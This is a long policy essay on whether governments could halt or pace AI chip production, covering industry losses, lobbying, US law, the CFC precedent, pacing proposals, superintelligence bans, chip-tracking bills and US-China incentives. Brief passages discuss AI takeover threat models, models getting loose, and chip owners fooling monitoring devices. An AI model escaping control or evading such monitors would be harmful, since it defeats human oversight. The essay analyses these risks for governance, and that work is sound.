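With a 10% gain in income, a ten-year pause and a loss of 40 years in a catastrophe, a pause breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should therefore reject the pause, while someone who puts it at 20% and thinks a pause would halve it should accept. Counting future generations, which the calculation omits, would lower the threshold. Allowing for the possibility that AI would raise incomes by far more than 10% would raise it. Opponents and advocates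 who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

The financial losses are easier to measure. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers accounted for 93% of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company has also committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters before. Much of the latest increase comes from multi-year memory contracts, so a sudden halt would quickly spread Nvidia's losses to its suppliers.

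The biggest buyers of AI chips have similar sums at stake. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, which is more than 2% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. This overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and because much of the equipment was imported, and imports do not count towards GDP. Even so, ending the boom abruptly could well cause a recession.

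The boom is costing these companies money too. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. Each of them spends partly because its rivals do, so a limit that applied to all of them could save them money, and it would make the chips they already own more valuable. Their shareholders would probably still lose overall, because they bought at prices that assume years of AI growth. But Nvidia only gains from the spending, so it has a much clearer reason than its customers to fight a halt.

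Outside the United States, the losses would fall mostly on Taiwan and South Korea. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and Bernstein's estimates imply that Samsung and SK hynix earned about $16 billion from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the third quarter of 2026. Many of the factories would still have work. Logic plants already make mostly other products, and memory makers could return some capacity to ordinary memory for phones and laptops, at lower profit. The packaging lines that TSMC built for AI chips have fewer other uses.

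### Why a few big losers usually beat many small winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. People benefit from a policy whether or not they campaigned for it, so most members of a large group do nothing. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

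Nvidia is close to that extreme case. Its profits are running at about $261 billion a year. Assuming a one-year halt would wipe out those profits, lobbying that reduced the chance of a halt by one in ten thousand would be worth $26 million to the company. That is about four times the $6.04 million it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). A citizen who valued a halt at $10,000 would gain one dollar from an equal increase in its probability, and could hardly bring that about alone.

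The political scientist James Q. Wilson refined the theory by asking separately who bears a policy's costs and who receives its benefits. A chip halt would concentrate its costs on a few companies and spread its benefits, if it worked, over everybody. Wilson called the politics of such measures "entrepreneurial", because they need a skilled advocate for an unorganised public, and often a scandal or crisis as well. Such measures do sometimes pass, as in 1966, when Congress imposed safety rules on car makers after the campaigner Ralph Nader had attacked the industry's record and General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. On this theory, the chip industry has a large advantage, but it shrinks when voters follow the issue.

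### Lobbying, elections and Jensen Huang

Nvidia went from four lobbyists in 2022 to 34 in 2025, and its annual lobbying spending rose from $90,000 to nearly $5 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Infobae puts the company's 2025 spending at $6 million. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, told CBS News that Nvidia would not let the group acknowledge the government's national security concerns. Nvidia replied that its general counsel, who helped direct the group's lobbying, is forthright and respectful. That campaign was about selling chips to China. Nvidia would presumably fight a production halt harder, because it would threaten almost the whole company.

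OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The amounts Infobae lists from the three filings total only $5.79 million, a gap it attributes to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are small for such companies. Nvidia's $2.15 million for the quarter equals about four minutes of its profits, so its current spending is a poor guide to how much it could spend if a halt became a real prospect.

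Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, was the industry's most prominent opponent of a slowdown. In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, he said at a San Francisco conference to "run as fast as you can". He said that new regulation was unnecessary and that companies should hold products back until they knew them to be safe, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). This addresses concerns about unsafe products, but not about what a model might do inside the laboratory before its release.

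Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November over personal conduct and that the board does not intend to bring him back. Nvidia lost an unusually well-connected advocate, but it has the same financial interest in opposing chip restrictions under any chief executive.

The industry's election spending in 2026 came mostly from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that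 Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First more than $63 million.

Leading the Future's money had mixed results. The group spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic congressional primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In heavily Republican South Carolina, the group's favoured Senate candidate lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". NDTV Profit counts wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the group backed and 10 of the 17 Public First backed, but many of the 48 were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the observers he interviewed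 took this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become.

Public First's victories offer only limited encouragement to campaigners for a chip halt. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. The victories were for oversight, and they show that money is available for safety rules, not for closing factories. Opponents of regulation also have an easier task, because they can block a federal bill at any one stage, while its supporters must get it through the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto.

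### What American law allows

Villasenor wrote in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose a moratorium on training large models. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists to protect competition, whereas a moratorium would make companies stop and restart training at the same time. He expected an immediate court challenge to any moratorium, whether from an agency or Congress.

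He also argued that violations of a training moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect, because computing power is easy to obtain and has countless permitted uses. A halt to chip production would avoid this objection, because chip factories are much harder to hide. However, existing statutes only partly settle whether there is legal authority to impose such a halt.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Where it falls short |
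|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Restrict exports of chips, tools and software, and some foreign goods made with American technology | Does not stop American factories from selling to American buyers |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act (1962) | Restrict imports that threaten national security | Does not cover domestic production; presidents have mostly used it to protect domestic industries |
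| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block transactions with a foreign interest in a declared emergency | Requires a threat that comes largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials and factory capacity | Aims to secure supplies for defense, not to end a civilian product |

Export controls are probably the strongest of these tools, because most AI chips come from Taiwanese factories that depend on American equipment and software. A president could seriously damage production there by withholding spare parts and support. But this would also disrupt the production of phone processors, which are made on the same machines, and coercing Taiwan would be a poor way to start an agreement that needs its cooperation.

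A president who combined old statutes to close a large industry would also face the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political significance. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine applies to national security powers. A new statute would avoid this problem. Villasenor points out that Congress's power over commerce has limits, but manufacturing a product that companies sell in every state is well within them.

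No bill he considered would have done this. The strictest recent proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has a different target. According to Free Beacon, it would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports.

The companies would then argue that the government owed them compensation. The Fifth Amendment says that the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. If officials seized existing chips, they would almost certainly have to pay. A ban on making new ones is different, and several old cases favour the government:

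- In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the brewing of beer without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value.
- In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract for steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.
- In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment.

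*Omnia* suggests that the government would not have to pay compensation if a ban ruined the contracts behind Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments. But modern courts also weigh a rule's economic impact and investors' expectations, and they might view a ten-year peacetime ban less favorably than a wartime order. A company would therefore have some grounds for a claim, but its case would not be especially strong.

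Compensation is therefore mostly a political choice, and Krueger wants governments to compensate generously. The cost depends on what they pay for. Nvidia's market value is about $6 trillion, not far below what the federal government spends in a year, so fully compensating shareholders is out of the question. Buying back all 20.2 million existing frontier chips at an assumed average of $25,000 each would cost about $505 billion. The four big technology companies plan to invest more than that in 2026, but no Congress has ever spent so much on closing an industry. Helping workers and suppliers would cost much less and might win over more members of Congress per dollar.

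The First Amendment is a weaker obstacle to a chip halt than to a training ban. Villasenor thinks there is a good, though untested, argument that companies have a right to train models on data they obtained lawfully. Chip makers could not easily claim that making chips is speech. They could cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, and argue that AI depends on chips as newspapers depend on ink. But that tax singled out the press. A halt aimed at dangerous capabilities, regardless of the content of models' output, would probably face a more lenient test. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court accepted national security reasons for a law that threatened to close a platform with 170 million American users.

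The law makes it hard for a president to impose a halt alone, but it would probably not stop a determined Congress. Getting the 60 votes needed in the Senate is a bigger obstacle to legislation than the courts are.

### Whether a freeze would protect the leaders

Smaller AI companies suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies calling for it. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research organisation backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR, in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with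 the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects locked-out rivals to sell themselves to the leaders or go out of business.

The strength of this objection depends on the measure. Under a plain production halt, followers could keep training on the chips they had and might close a six-month gap through better methods. But they could not buy a larger cluster, and the leaders already own or rent most of the best ones. The hardwired pause would fix the ranking much more firmly because nobody could train a better model at all, as its co-authors concede.

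In September 2026 four consumers made the competition argument in a federal lawsuit. WKAR reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making an illegal deal to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for. The suit threatens voluntary pacing, because antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. It threatens a government halt much less, because Congress can order companies to do what they could not lawfully agree to do, and antitrust law generally protects their right to lobby for such an order. If the suit succeeds, companies that want a slowdown will have more reason to ask for legislation. Infobae reports that OpenAI has already talked to officials in Washington about antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors.

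Governments could limit the leaders' profits by capping prices, requiring them to license their models to competitors, or taxing the windfall. But the prospect of those profits is one of the few reasons a leading laboratory has to support a pause. A tax that satisfied Cohere might lose OpenAI's support. Governments would have to leave the leaders better off than they expect to be if the race continues. That may be possible while the race is so expensive, but it would still look like a favour to them.

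### Could a substitute change the industry's mind?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known case of an industry coming to support a ban on its own product. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but producers resisted further limits. DuPont, the largest, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because CFCs were cheaper and new rules looked unlikely.

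By 1986 scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica and regulation looked likely again. DuPont endorsed international limits that year. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the parties to the treaty agreed to phase them out completely.

DuPont changed its position on CFC regulation before its substitutes were on the market. It had said it could develop them within about five years if regulation created demand, because no customer would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. The threat of a ban made the substitutes worth developing, and the prospect of selling them then made the ban easier to accept. An international agreement also suited American producers better than a national law that left their European competitors unregulated.

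Inference-only chips resemble the CFC substitutes in some ways. A few companies make the existing product and could make the replacement. Customers would keep a service they value, and a ban would create a market for the replacement that it might not win otherwise. AMD, which has agreed to buy the inference-chip maker Taalas, could gain from such a ban. Nvidia licensed technology from another inference-chip company, Groq, in December 2025, so it would also have technology to build on.

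The differences are larger, however:

| | CFC substitutes | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading producer's sales at risk | About 2% at DuPont | Most of the 93% that Nvidia earns from data centers |
| Does the substitute do the same job? | Nearly: a refrigerator still cools | Only in part: customers cannot train new models |
| Who is best placed to sell it? | The existing producers | Possibly Nvidia's competitors |
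| What a cheat gains | Some cheap refrigerant | Possibly a lead in the most powerful AI |

The first row damages the analogy most. DuPont could afford to give up CFCs even if the substitutes disappointed, whereas Nvidia would be risking the whole company. Its position depends on chips that both train and run models, and on software that developers know well. Much of that advantage would disappear if every chip ran only approved models. Memory makers would have doubts too, since a chip with a model wired into it needs far less HBM.

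The CFC case offers a partial answer to the problem of windfall profits. When the United States limited production, it gave the permits to existing producers, who stood to gain from higher prices. Congress then taxed CFCs from 1990, which took back part of the gain and made substitutes more competitive. The producers had already accepted the phase-out by then, so the tax did not turn them against the treaty. This suggests that governments should set the limit first and decide how to divide the profits later, although companies that remember the CFC tax would expect a similar one.

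A substitute is therefore more likely to split the AI industry than to win it over. AMD, the inference start-ups, and laboratories with strong models and large bills could gain from a hardwired pause, while Nvidia would probably remain opposed. This split depends on companies believing that some limit is coming, as DuPont did in 1986. An early sign of the split would be a large chip maker asking Congress for a rule that favours inference-only products.

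## The case for smaller steps first

Many people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic do not want governments to stop making chips, at least not yet. Some want to make sure governments could still halt AI development later, some want to slow it down now, and others would ban superintelligence and leave most other AI alone. Congress is close to passing several chip controls, mainly to hold back China, and parts of them would be useful in a production halt. Supporters of a halt disagree about whether such measures would bring it closer or delay it.

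### Keeping the option open

Peter Barnett, one of the MIRI researchers who proposed a chip production moratorium in 2025, made a more cautious case in August 2026. *The Closing Window* asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. It describes 15 developments that could take the option away, in four groups:

- Hardware: governments lose track of existing chips or new production, or owners learn to fool the devices that monitor chips.
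- Training limits: developers no longer need a large cluster to build a dangerous model, because methods improve, training spreads over many small clusters, a new kind of AI appears, or limits on research fail.
- Dangerous models: a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, somebody releases or steals it, or a model that can run without human help gets loose.
- Politics: governments become unwilling or unable to act.

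Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because running one is much easier than training it. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Nobody could prove to a rival that they had deleted such a model, because the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different chips.

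He also rates how hard each development would be to reverse. His ratings for the five political ones are:

| Political development | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the public comes to support it | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| States refuse to let rivals verify what they are doing | Reversible |
| Leaders are unwilling to punish violations | Reversible |
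| AI development spreads to more countries, more states stop siding with the US or China, or those two go to war | Difficult |

He gives none of these his worst rating, "almost impossible", which he applies to continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI, and all three developments involving dangerous models. If he is right, political support for a halt could recover from a bad decade, but the technical conditions for one might not. That weakens the argument that governments should drop the subject because few politicians support a halt today. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though, and even a reversible development could take too long to reverse. The chip industry's influence, for example, could easily outlast the period in which a halt would work.

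*The Closing Window* recommends five kinds of preparation, which Barnett expects to cost relatively little:

- Find existing chips, build tamper-resistant location tracking into new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent chips through the cloud.
- Keep chip-making in few countries by controlling exports of the equipment.
- Pay for monitoring tools that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by a state.
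- Make developers report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of hardware.
- Start exchanging information with China, such as the locations of large data centers.

This list mostly protects against the hardware problems, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse at worst, and does little about the problems he rates as almost impossible to reverse. Reporting would warn a government that a dangerous model was coming, but nothing on the list would stop a company from training it or slow the improvement of methods. Governments would therefore still lose the option even if they did everything he recommends.

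A rough calculation shows how soon that might happen. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 1,000 chips, and a model like GPT-6 Astra takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training methods became 3x more efficient each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, 1,000 chips would be enough to train a model like Astra after about four years. At 60x, the high end, they would be enough after about 13 months. A more dangerous model would need more chips, which would give governments longer, but even four years is not long to negotiate a treaty.

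Barnett also says nobody knows where the points of no return are, such as how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should start preparing early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when they should move from preparing for a halt to imposing one, so a government could follow his advice for years without ever imposing one.

### Slowing development without stopping it

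Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. The idea became prominent in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

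The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but despite its title, it did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to wanted only the ability to pause later. In practice this is close to Barnett's position. The companies want the government involved because any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

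Amodei went further in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is risky under antitrust law, and the third depends on China and others. None of the three would by itself reduce chip production.

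The most detailed pacing plan comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote it in about a week and calls it tentative. It gives the US government four options:

1. Make companies stop improving their best models for a time, for example by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
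3. Allow companies to use AI in their AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Have independent assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, and set a legal limit on that risk.

The project suggests adopting these in order, but choosing only one of the middle two. The order is surprising because it begins with the most drastic measure, a complete stop. This is the simplest rule to enforce, and according to the project, the government could impose it today with little preparation. The later options would let development continue but would need auditors with deep access to the companies.

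Enforcing the safety share would take careful thought. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since much research does both. The project's solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work its competitors could also use.

Pacing might still allow a lot of danger under the project's risk limit, which the project itself calls "enormously high". In its example, which it stresses is only an illustration, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Pacing reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, with each of three companies running a risk of roughly 1% a month. If all three stayed exactly at that limit, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.

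It responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal. Slowing development in the United States alone could therefore provide about a year of extra time, whereas an international agreement might provide decades.

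The project's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now. They all think it should start by the time AI can do the whole job of a software engineer, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also agree on trying a mild version immediately, such as a safety share of 5–20%, partly so that officials learn how to run a stricter one.

Limits on the share of computing power a company can use to make its models more capable weaken as its total supply grows. If a company used half its computing power for this purpose, a law limiting the share to 5% would cut that use tenfold. But if the company's total supply then grew tenfold in two years, as MIRI forecast the world's would, 5% would be as much computing power as the original half. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share just to hold research where it was. Pacing would therefore work better, and for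 longer, if governments also limited the supply of new chips.

### Banning superintelligence instead of chips

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, rejects pacing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that slowing down on the way to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues.

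ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops one could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

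By the time a system meets this definition, the police can no longer enforce the law against it. The draft therefore covers earlier stages of development. It would make working on automating AI research a crime, and it would require developers to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people into doing serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies.

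The draft also regulates computing power. Designated suppliers would have to record who receives it, how much they get and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Inspectors could enter data centers and test models. In an emergency, the government could order a company to stop using its chips for six months at a time. So even a campaign that wants to ban the outcome proposes monitoring the computing power used to reach it, although the draft does not limit how many chips anyone may make or own.

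Other AI development would continue, as Miotti promises, only if the government applied the law leniently. Under ControlAI's draft, courts would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer's work had materially improved an AI skill such as hacking, and new general-purpose models tend to be better at hacking than earlier ones. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably, but a strict government could use the presumption to stop most frontier training.

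The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as "a first step toward an international agreement" and would require ministers to seek that agreement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some employees of AI companies support it, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Its chances should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.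 But Lau, Frame and colleagues put their Senate majority at 56 to 44 (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Chip controls that are close to becoming law

Export controls have far more support in Congress. The best-known current bill is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The department could choose inspections, statements by the companies, or chips that signal their location.

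The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

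Within weeks, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. DuPont's work on CFC substitutes also followed the threat of regulation. An industry's claim that a rule is technically infeasible is weak evidence when the industry would have to pay to comply. Barnett wants tracking that owners cannot switch off or tamper with, which Nvidia's software does not yet provide.

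On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that this one's future was uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. Congress had not released the final text by early December.

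A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. It has passed the Senate but still needs to pass the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The politics changed quickly. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. Lau and colleagues attribute much of the new push to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned but returned eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

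All four bills contain something that a production halt could use:

| Bill | Use in a production halt | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Helps governments find existing chips | Leaves out chips that stay in the United States, and most of those already abroad |
| MATCH Act | Helps keep advanced factories few enough to inspect | Monitors no factories |
| AI Overwatch Act | Gives cloud companies a reason to check who uses their chips | Restricts buyers, not production |
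| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Could serve as a model for rewarding people who report hidden chips | Covers only export violations |

The Chip Security Act would help a later halt most if the Commerce Department chose location signals and acted quickly. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are optional and need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive.

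The one-year deadline also lets untracked chips accumulate. If computing power outside the United States grows at the rate MIRI forecast for the world, about two thirds of the computing power there when the rule takes effect will have arrived untracked after Congress passed the law. A year later, tracked chips would provide about twice as much computing power as untracked ones. Barnett's warning would still apply, because it is about absolute numbers. The untracked chips would still exist, and a cheater would need only enough of them for one training run.

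The larger reason for doubt is that most supporters of these bills want China to have fewer chips and the United States to stay ahead. Many of them would probably oppose a halt that also stopped American companies.

### Would small steps lead to a halt or replace it?

Supporters of small steps argue that a halt needs monitoring and enforcement that nobody has built yet. Governments do not know where all the chips are, inspectors cannot reliably tell what a chip is doing, and no agency has ever enforced a limit on training. The AI Futures Project argues that starting early sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to control the pace of AI development more strictly later. Waiting is also risky, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a dangerous level, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

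Sanders objects to moderate steps. In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he compared AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where slowing down a little is not enough: "You hit the brakes." He also doubts the companies' promises to pause. His office told MeriTalk, as reported in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that no company had taken meaningful steps to back them up.

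Krueger warns that AI hardware, if it survives, will lead to mass surveillance. This implies another criticism of pacing, which leaves the hardware in place and lets factories make more. Krueger also told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI systems design their successors and hand over control to them unless the systems were clearly aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their developers intended. On that view, handing over control more slowly would not make it acceptable.

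Doubts about sincerity are a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but a weak one against the AI Futures Project's plan, which would be law and would begin with a complete stop. Whether slowing down achieves anything depends on what people do with the extra time. If researchers use it to make AI safer, pacing reduces the danger, from 75% to 40% in the project's example. Anyone who believes those figures should prefer pacing to an uncontrolled race, and an effective ban to either. Krueger's point about hardware is harder to answer, because every year of pacing without a limit on chips leaves more of them for a later government to find.

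The test ban treaty of 1963 shows how a small step can replace a larger one. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but they settled for one that allowed tests underground. The fallout decreased, and so did public pressure. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and a comprehensive ban signed in 1996 has never entered into force. The treaty on CFCs, by contrast, began with a partial cut, and within three years its members agreed to a complete phase-out.

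The CFC treaty limited production of the harmful substance, and governments could tighten it by lowering the limit. The test ban removed the most visible harm but left the weapons programmes running. Pacing could resemble either treaty. A legal limit that governments can lower each year is more like the CFC treaty, while a promise by companies to admit evaluators might calm the public without restraining the companies.

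Campaigners can support smaller steps while still seeking a ban. ControlAI wants an outright ban, but it also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Some of the bill's other supporters may not help to win a ban, though. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praised the bill by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", which suggests that he values safety measures because they allow AI to advance faster.

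### What would count as evidence

If Congress passed the Chip Security Act in 2026 and a chip halt in 2030, the sequence alone would not show that the first led to the second. A disaster in 2029 might explain the halt just as well. Better evidence would be that the larger measure relied on tools or records from the smaller one. For example, Congress might extend location tracking to data centers in the United States, or American and Chinese inspectors might use export control records to check each other's declarations.

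Votes in Congress would also be evidence. If members who had supported tracking but opposed a production limit later supported one, and said it was because tracking had worked, the small step probably mattered. The evidence would be stronger if they changed their minds before a disaster.

Other signs would suggest that small steps were blocking larger ones. Politicians might cite the Chip Security Act as a reason not to go further, or AI companies might point to their embedded evaluators when opposing legal limits. If the defense bill passes, the Commerce Department's choice of tracking mechanism will be an early test of whether small steps help or hinder larger ones. Location signals would give a later government much of what it needs to count chips abroad, while written assurances from companies would give it very little.

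## Whether the United States and China could agree and keep to it

Even if Congress were willing to close chip factories, its members would ask what would stop China from continuing to make chips, and Chinese leaders would ask the same about the United States. This is the most common objection from people who call a halt infeasible. Three contributors to Mint, who think a pause could last, summarise their opponents' view as a belief that the two countries "desperately fear falling behind each other".

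The objection combines four doubts. One or both governments might prefer a race to a mutual halt. They might be unable to detect cheating, or unable to punish it. And the places with the factories (Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan) might refuse to take part.

### Would both governments want a halt?

In what game theorists call an assurance game, each side most wants both to stop and races only because it doubts that the other will. Reliable inspections are enough to resolve that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other stops, so an agreement also needs a punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating. The proposal for a hardwired pause mostly assumes an assurance game, because it takes as given that both countries want a mutual pause.

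The two governments' incentives depend on how dangerous they think advanced AI is. A government that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control has nothing to gain from building it first, while one that expects to control it may see a decisive military advantage in doing so.

Whether a country would prefer a halt also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1, losing it is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −10 and a mutual halt is worth 0. A country with an 80% chance of winning should prefer a halt only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 6%. A country with a 20% chance should prefer a halt even if AI is perfectly safe. On this reasoning, the United States is harder to persuade than China, but the example leaves out China's objection that a halt would also freeze the American lead.

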